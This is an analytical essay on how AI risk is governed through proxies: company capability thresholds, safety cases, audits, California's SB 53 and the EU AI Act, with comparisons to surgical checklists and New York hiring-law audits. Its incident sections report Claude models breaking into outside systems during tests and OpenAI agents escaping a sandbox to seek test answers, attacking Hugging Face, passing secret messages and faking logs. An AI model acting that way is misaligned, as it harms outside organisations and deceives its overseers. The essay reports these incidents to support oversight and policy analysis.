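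Judgement can also make a company more cautious. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research crossed if the rate of AI progress has doubled, or if the company expects it to double, and in either case the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

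In November, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

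Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It hadn't observed its current models meeting the threshold. The day before the filing, in the document published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. A rule based only on test results for existing models would have let the company wait longer.

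### One danger, several definitions

Other companies have drawn their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The differences are easiest to see for cyberattacks:

| Framework | What counts as crossing the threshold | What a tester has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | There is no cyber threshold | Nothing |
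| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | The model helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Extra harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, "High" (version 2, April 2025) | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (version 2, April 2025) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | What the model can do |

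The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A very capable model may add little harm if only a few trusted customers can use it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said that AI-assisted cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that it wasn't clear where the threshold should be. Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category in February 2026 without saying where the threshold should be, though it still tests models for these abilities.

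All three companies also make some allowance for what their competitors do, or warn that their own precautions won't be enough. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI considers how much risk its models add beyond what other developers have already created.

Anterola and colleagues want to translate the definitions into a common unit, the expected harm per year:

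*expected harm = N × P × H*

The expected harm from attacks is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from each success. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $60 million, so the model has added $40 million. If the developer restricts access enough to prevent 90% of the added harm, $4 million remains. Publishing the weights could push the added harm above $40 million, because users could remove the model's protections.

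An attacker usually has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose three stages each succeed 90% of the time and a fourth succeeds 1% of the time. The whole attack then works about 0.7% of the time. A model that makes the first three stages certain to succeed raises this only to 1%, while a model that raises the fourth stage to 90% brings it to about 66%. The first model could still get a high average score across all four skills, even though it barely helps an attacker.

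The formula clarifies what people disagree about, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their values for illustration. They start from a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. Their proposal for AI research is more practical because it measures how fast models are improving and doesn't require an estimate of the harm.

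Companies may also have to act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet its definition of "Critical". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links this evidence to stronger monitoring and security and to the pace of development. Acting on preliminary evidence is a reasonable way to use a threshold that nobody can measure exactly.

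### When the test does the damage

In 2026, several models did real harm during tests of how dangerous they were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

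*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a live company database and another scanned about 9,000 targets. A third published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems.

Anthropic didn't notice the incidents at the time. It began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems, and found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

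Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrote that the environment had accidentally given the model false information, which the model believed. That is partly fair, but Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A separate incident supports the view that the models were partly at fault. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

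An evaluation of hacking ability can correctly show that a model is good at hacking. It doesn't measure whether the test environment will contain the model, and in these cases the harm came from failed containment. Under if-then commitments, the result is supposed to determine the safeguards, so testers have to run the test before anyone knows which safeguards the model needs. They also deliberately switch off the usual cyber safeguards to find out what the model could do without them. The model may therefore be at its most dangerous during the test, so the containment has to be good enough for the worst result the testers might get.

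Rittel and Webber said that every attempt to solve a wicked problem has consequences. Testing a capable AI agent can have them too, unlike most measurement, such as taking a patient's temperature, which seems harmless however often it is repeated. As with a new explosive, testers need a safe place to work before they know how powerful the agent is.

It isn't clear whether European law covers this kind of testing. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act applies once a model is on the market but not while its developer runs it with the safeguards off. The counterargument is that some of the Act's duties, such as notifying the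 Commission, can start before a model's release. The Commission may soon have to take a position. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as early as that month.

### Safety cases

Since no single test can settle whether a model is safe, developers have started to write longer arguments. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard, because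 each new level of ability brings new complexity.

In November, OpenAI described the safeguards it was then using. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

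Meeting the 35-second limit is a tame problem that a safety case could include. An engineer can give the order, time the response, and fix the system if it takes a minute. But the limit doesn't cover the time before somebody gives the order. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a fast stop button wouldn't have helped anyone notice it sooner.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a fuller argument. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting in secret. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do without Anthropic knowing about it. Four arguments support that claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the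 models received, and tests of their behaviour. Other claims are about whether Anthropic would catch a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe.

This reopens some questions that a test score closes. A critic can dispute one of the eight claims while accepting the rest. One claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which would not be explicit in a test score. The report also lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

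SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for smaller hazards, such as models that tamper with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". The change is small, but a test of hacking skill would not have prompted it, because the score would have been the same before and after the incidents.

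A safety case can still make a problem look more settled than it is. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal and a 10% chance that such a model would get past the monitoring, then multiplies them to get a risk of 0.5%. A model that hid its goal from the testers is probably good at hiding other things too. If that raises its chance of getting past the monitoring to 80%, the risk is 4%, eight times as high. The overall conclusion can be badly wrong even when each claim looks well supported on its own. Anthropic accepts a version of this concern in its policy, which says that once AI can automate research, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

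The argument also has to end with a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and evidence about the model can't settle that. Churchman's worry about caveats also applies, since the limitations take up one short part of Anthropic's 186-page report.

Whether a safety case keeps the problem open therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders can challenge it and what happens if they do. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence, or if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The reviewer can publish its disagreements but can't stop a release. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for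 third parties to decide which developers have to make these arguments and which arguments are good enough.

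## When do checklists and audits reduce harm?

An outside check on a company's safety work is worth having only if it makes someone safer, and the best evidence on whether checks do this comes from surgery. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating rooms. Among other steps, the surgical team confirms the patient's identity and operation, checks that antibiotics were given in the hour before the first cut, and counts the sponges and instruments.

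### The surgical checklist

Researchers tried the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and compared surgical patients before and after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or about one fewer per 143 operations, and complications fell from 17% to 11%, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, a study of the checklist's later use in Madagascar. The checklist changed what teams did as well as what they wrote down, with staff carrying out six basic safety steps 66% of the time, up from 33% before.

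*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that the UK and Canada then made surgical checklists compulsory. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths in the months before and after hospitals adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, a study of heart surgery, describes this as a reduction of only 8.5%, which wasn't statistically significant.

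Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate the eight hospitals in the 2009 study reached with it, though the two studies covered different mixes of operations. Within the 2009 study, patients in places with fewer resources benefited most.

The hospitals may also have adopted the checklist officially without following it in practice. Ontario made them publish how often they used it, and they reported using it almost every time. Research elsewhere makes that hard to believe. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a study of 11,151 patients in which staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% and completed a median of 16 of its 22 items. Deaths in that study still fell significantly, so a partly completed checklist may be better than none.

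Berry, Edmondson and colleagues argue in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017) that a checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. They developed a voluntary twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina. Each participating hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders to run it. This is very different from ordering hospitals to start using a form. But keen hospitals are more likely to volunteer, so their enthusiasm could explain part of any good results.

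Training doesn't guarantee fewer deaths either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which surgical teams received training and coaching. Wound infections after bowel operations fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall death rate was 0.9% before the training and 1.0% after it.

Most of these studies compare the same hospitals before and after, so they can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in the meantime. A better Scottish study, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, also looked at patients who hadn't had surgery. It reports that deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6%, and fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Other patients showed no such trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals can't explain the fall. However,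 the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed.

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, the checklist saved about one life in every 1,700 operations, which is well worth a few minutes of a team's time. The checklist probably saves lives where teams used to skip important steps and now actually carry them out, but a government that makes it compulsory can't be sure that either condition holds.

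### From the work to the paperwork

Ontario counted completed checklists because nobody could watch every operation. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that a lot of auditing works the same way. Auditors can't observe most of what an organisation does and often lack the expertise to judge it. So they look at how the organisation controls itself, checking whether it has a procedure and whether its records show that people followed it. Managers learn what auditors look for and arrange the work to produce good records. Eventually people treat good records as proof of good work, and audits reassure the public even though nobody examined the work itself.

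Power described a tendency, based mostly on the spread of auditing in Britain, and didn't measure how often it does harm. Many audits do catch fraud and carelessness. But his argument explains why it matters what an inspector looks at. In an operating room, an inspector could check that a form has a box for counting sponges. A better inspector would find out whether anyone counted them. Neither would know whether fewer patients went home with a sponge inside them unless somebody also tracked the patients.

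### What a bias audit calculates

In July 2023, New York City brought this kind of check to AI software that employers use to screen job applicants or decide whom to promote. Local Law 144 requires an employer to hire an independent auditor every year to look for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the software.

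For software that selects candidates, the auditor works out an *impact ratio* for each group:

*impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men. If it advances 48 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. If it advances 47, the ratio is 0.78. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination, so the software passes with 48 women and fails with 47.

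Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination would apply.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. If 100 men and 100 women applied and the software treated both groups identically, chance would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about one time in ten. With 1,000 of each, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but the ratio would still be 0.80.

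Neither an impact ratio of 0.80 nor one of 0.78 measures whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would usually get a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. The impact ratio wouldn't reveal this mistake if the software made it equally often for men and women. The required audit also leaves out age and disability.

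When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is a perfect 1. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

Missing information can make even the basic calculation unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question. In the example with 48 successful women, suppose another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 48 out of 120, or 40%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If the software advanced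 them all, the ratio would be 0.94. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors learned even less about the software. The law lets them use test data when there isn't enough real data, and some generated applicants' scores at random. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find a published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

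### What the city's inspectors found

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The study can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer needed one.

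The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against posting a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Each audit contains many ratios, so this is compatible with the finding of nine in 386.

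The law changed at least one company's behavior. The company told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but used it elsewhere. Whether applicants were better off depends on how biased the human recruiters were, and no law requires anyone to audit them.

The state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, Timko and Schmidt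 report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed its limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and to use its technical experts more. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

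Better inspectors would catch more faulty audits, but they still wouldn't know whether the law had reduced discrimination, because the city has no list of the employers that use hiring software and no record of how applicants fared before the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether discrimination has gone up or down.

### Who checks the frontier AI laws?

The laws on the most advanced AI models also rely heavily on documents. The EU adds a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

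| Rules | Does the document exist? | Did the company follow it? | Did the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company must publish a safety framework | The attorney general can sue, but no one has to check regularly | No one has to check |
| New York RAISE Act | Same, plus a disclosure statement for the state | The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but requires no audit | No one has to check |
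| EU code of practice | The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office can ask for more information | Partly: the company tests the model, often with outside evaluators, and the Commission can run its own tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company must publish a safety framework | An independent auditor checks every year from 2028 | The audit doesn't have to cover this |

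In California, the document can contain almost anything, because SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, but the final law doesn't. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, criticizes the law for leaving enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers could be quite effective, since employees know far more than an outsider could and SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

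Illinois goes furthest in checking whether companies follow their written commitments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the state's independent audits with the self-reporting that California, New York and parts of the EU AI Act rely on. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise and examine both the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls.

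An audit of this kind could catch a company that promises to test its models for hacking ability and then doesn't. It is less useful when a company promises very little. Suppose one developer's framework lists ten safety tests and the developer runs nine of them, while a second lists two and runs both. Only the second passes the audit, even though the first did more testing. This gives both companies a reason to promise fewer tests in the future.

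The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. There is good evidence that this matters and that regulators can do something about it. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution in which companies and their auditors reported false data. In one of these studies, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Air pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so an AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck. But Illinois could copy how Gujarat's auditors were chosen and paid without solving that problem first.

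### The first year of SB 53

Defenders of these laws reply that nobody can hold a company to account without records. Before SB 53, a company that broke a safety promise mostly risked bad publicity. Once it has to publish the promise, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something people can monitor and enforce. Deadlines also help, because a company that fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days has broken the law, whatever its reasons.

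The records should also help lawmakers write better rules later. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that experts don't yet agree on which behaviour is dangerous, so a state should collect evidence before setting technical requirements. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, though they think California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. These are reasonable arguments for a first law, but they depend on the state receiving the reports, and in 2026 the most important report didn't have to be sent to the state.

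The law had an early test in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its safety framework had been ambiguous. The case supports both sides, because the group would have had much less basis for its accusation without a published framework, and because the wording OpenAI called ambiguous was its own.

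The second test was much more serious. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents had done it during an internal test of hacking ability. They had escaped from a sealed test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were communicating, and about 700 joined the attack.

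California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the hack could fall short of it. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

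Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the hack might meet some of these conditions but probably not the last. They noted that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A report from METR and Redwood Research in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case that the agents were deceptive much stronger than it looked at the hearing, although the state could still say that the hack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

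This reporting rule requires a company to decide whether its model was being deceptive, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether to tell the state. Working that out usually takes an investigation, which the report should help to start. Shorter deadlines, like the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, don't help, because they apply only to incidents that meet the definition.

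The state's other source of information, the regular summary of risks from internal use, could reveal problems with unreleased models, like one of those behind the hack. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

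After the hack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Both responses followed from public disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from a report that the law required.

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the METR and Redwood investigators, whom OpenAI chose to let in. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A state inspector with the power to demand records could have asked about both.

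## When does a proxy help, and how can it be kept open to revision?

A proxy is worth using if it works better than whatever the regulator would do without it. Training compute, test scores and audits can all mislead, but a regulator who gave them up would still have to decide which of several hundred models to examine first.

Daviter compares taming with two other ways of handling a wicked problem. A government that tries to *solve* one takes on as much of it as possible at once, either by bringing in everyone affected or by coordinating all the relevant departments from the centre. A government that *copes* lets several bodies work on different parts. It accepts that their policies will overlap and sometimes contradict each other, and it keeps correcting them. For AI, solving might mean a single agency that deals with weapons, jobs, bias and everything else. If a government coped instead,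 health regulators, data protection offices and cybersecurity agencies might each handle the harms they know best, without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

Daviter doubts that solving works, though it sounds the most responsible. After the September 11 attacks, the US government moved much of its emergency work into the Department of Homeland Security. Studies that Daviter cites found that the department's focus on terrorism took staff and attention away from other dangers and left the country less prepared. Involving more people can also backfire. Sweden gave local groups more say in managing its wildlife, partly to build trust, and researchers found that the quality of discussion fell.

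Taming is much easier to run than either alternative, which Daviter calls governability. But it sacrifices "problem reflexivity", the capacity to keep rethinking what the problem is.

Daviter concludes that no strategy is always best. Coping, for example, is a poor choice when mistakes can't be undone. It also depends on people noticing when a policy has gone wrong, and some of the writers Daviter cites doubt that people can do this with a wicked problem. AI has both difficulties. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and one of Anthropic's models broke into an outside system about seven months before the company noticed. So there is a decent case for taming part of the problem and setting some clear duties in advance. But supporters of coping judge a policy by how quickly people can find and fix its errors, and we can judge a compute threshold the same way.

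### Why a crude line can beat careful judgement

Lawyers have a similar debate about *rules* and *standards*. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

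A rule usually costs more to create than a standard because someone has to work out in advance where the line should go. It costs less to use because people don't have to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court doesn't have to work that out in each case. Suppose a rule for AI models costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each model. For 500 models, the rule would cost $15 million in total, compared with $251 million for the standard. For 15 models, the standard would be cheaper, at $8.5 million compared with about $10.2 million.

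On these numbers, a government should use a rule to sort hundreds of models and a standard to decide what safeguards the few most advanced ones need. The European AI Act roughly does this, since its threshold is a rule and the duty to assess and mitigate risks from models above it is a standard.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires of them. A developer can tell that its training run will pass 10^26 operations and budget for the tests. If the law covered "dangerous" models instead, many developers would sincerely conclude that it didn't cover theirs. Similarly, most of the employers that answered researchers' questions about New York City's hiring law said it didn't apply to them.

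A rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. A speed limit applies to a careful driver on an empty road but allows 50 miles an hour in thick fog. In the example with 500 models, the standard costs $236 million more than the rule, so the rule is the better choice unless its extra mistakes would do more than $236 million of harm. A single missed AI model might do that much harm. A crude rule is therefore most useful at a stage where somebody can still correct its mistakes.

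The AI thresholds may need more correction than most rules. Rules are hard to write mainly because of the research they require, and Hooker complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. A threshold picked without that research is easy to write as well as to apply, but it is less likely to be in the right place.

### Conditions for a useful proxy

The evidence from hospitals, hiring software and AI models suggests that a proxy is useful when:

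- It tracks the harm now. A link that held when lawmakers chose the proxy may have weakened since.
- Gaming it is expensive or does some good anyway. A hospital that shortens its waits by treating people sooner has helped them, but one that edits its records hasn't.
- People can live with the cost of what it misses.
- Officials use it as a trigger and not as a verdict.
- Some particular person or body has to look for what it leaves out, and has the money and information to do so.
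- Officials can revise it cheaply, and faster than the link to harm decays.

A proxy doesn't have to do equally well on all six. A thermometer is a fairly poor guide to infection, but doctors mostly use it to decide whether to look further, and a patient who gets worse can come back. The harm from misses matters most because it determines how well the proxy has to do on the other five. An email filter that misses one scam in five is still worth having, but missing one in five of the models that could help start a pandemic would be terrible unless something else caught them.

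Officials most often neglect the duty to look for what a proxy leaves out. The English eye clinic's delayed follow-up appointments are one example. Similarly, under California's law on frontier models, nobody has the job of finding dangerous models below the threshold.

Some of the conditions also conflict. If an official can change a number quickly, companies have a good reason to lobby that official. Requiring an act of parliament to change the number makes it safer from lobbying, but it will then probably be out of date.

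### One hundred models

Imagine that developers release 100 models in a year and that 5 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 4 of the dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so only 1 of the 77 unflagged models is dangerous. A few years later, developers can get the same abilities from less compute. They again release 100 models, including 5 dangerous ones, but the same threshold now flags only 2 of the dangerous models, along with 19 harmless ones. Of the 79 unflagged models, 3 are dangerous.

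| | At first | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Dangerous models not flagged | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless models not flagged | 76 | 76 |
| Models sorted correctly | 80% | 78% |
| Flagged models that are dangerous | 17% | 10% |

The threshold's overall accuracy has hardly changed, because most models are harmless and it still classifies those as well as before. But it now misses three times as many dangerous models.

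How much this matters depends on what happens to the unflagged models. Suppose their developers still have to report accidents, outside researchers can test them, and the regulator can order a full examination of any model that looks suspicious. If this lighter oversight catches nine out of ten dangerous models before they do harm, about one gets through every ten years at first, rising later to about one every three years. That is a real decline in safety, but the regulator has time to notice it and respond.

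Now suppose the law treats all unflagged models as safe, so nobody watches them. At first one dangerous model gets through each year, and later three do. It could be even worse, because hospitals and banks that would have run their own checks may stop once a model is officially considered safe.

The lighter watch still has to work well. If it catches only one dangerous model in three, two still get through each year once the threshold has weakened. A law that keeps the right to examine unflagged models but provides no staff to do it isn't much better than one that declares them safe.

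A regulator who examines only flagged models may also misread the decline. The share of flagged models that turn out to be dangerous falls from 17% to 10%, which looks as if models are getting safer and could even seem a reason to raise the threshold. To check, the regulator has to examine some unflagged models too. If it picks 10 of the 79 at random, it has about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the three dangerous ones. Over three years like this, the chance rises to about 70%.

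### Correcting the European threshold

The European AI Act allows officials to correct both kinds of mistake. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that contests its model's classification has to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria for designating a model that the threshold missed. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model can handle. According to the European Commission, how autonomous a model is or how well it uses tools can decide whether it is designated. This addition is sensible because training compute doesn't reflect the tools that users add later. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new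 reasons.

Developers have much stronger reasons to correct a false alarm than a missed danger. In the example, the developers of the 19 harmless flagged models would save money by contesting the result. The developer of the dangerous unflagged model would probably rather keep quiet, so someone else has to find the mistake.

The Act gives part of that job to a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority and can lead to a designation. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but its AI Office can refuse. So the panel has to persuade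 the office to look at a model, possibly without having seen much evidence itself.

The panel also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained its full powers a year later. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until June 1, 2026, so for most of that year nobody could send an alert.

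Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold itself when necessary to keep up with the technology. It can do this without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this to six. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs more than double in size in six months, but amending the threshold this way is still much quicker than ordinary legislation.

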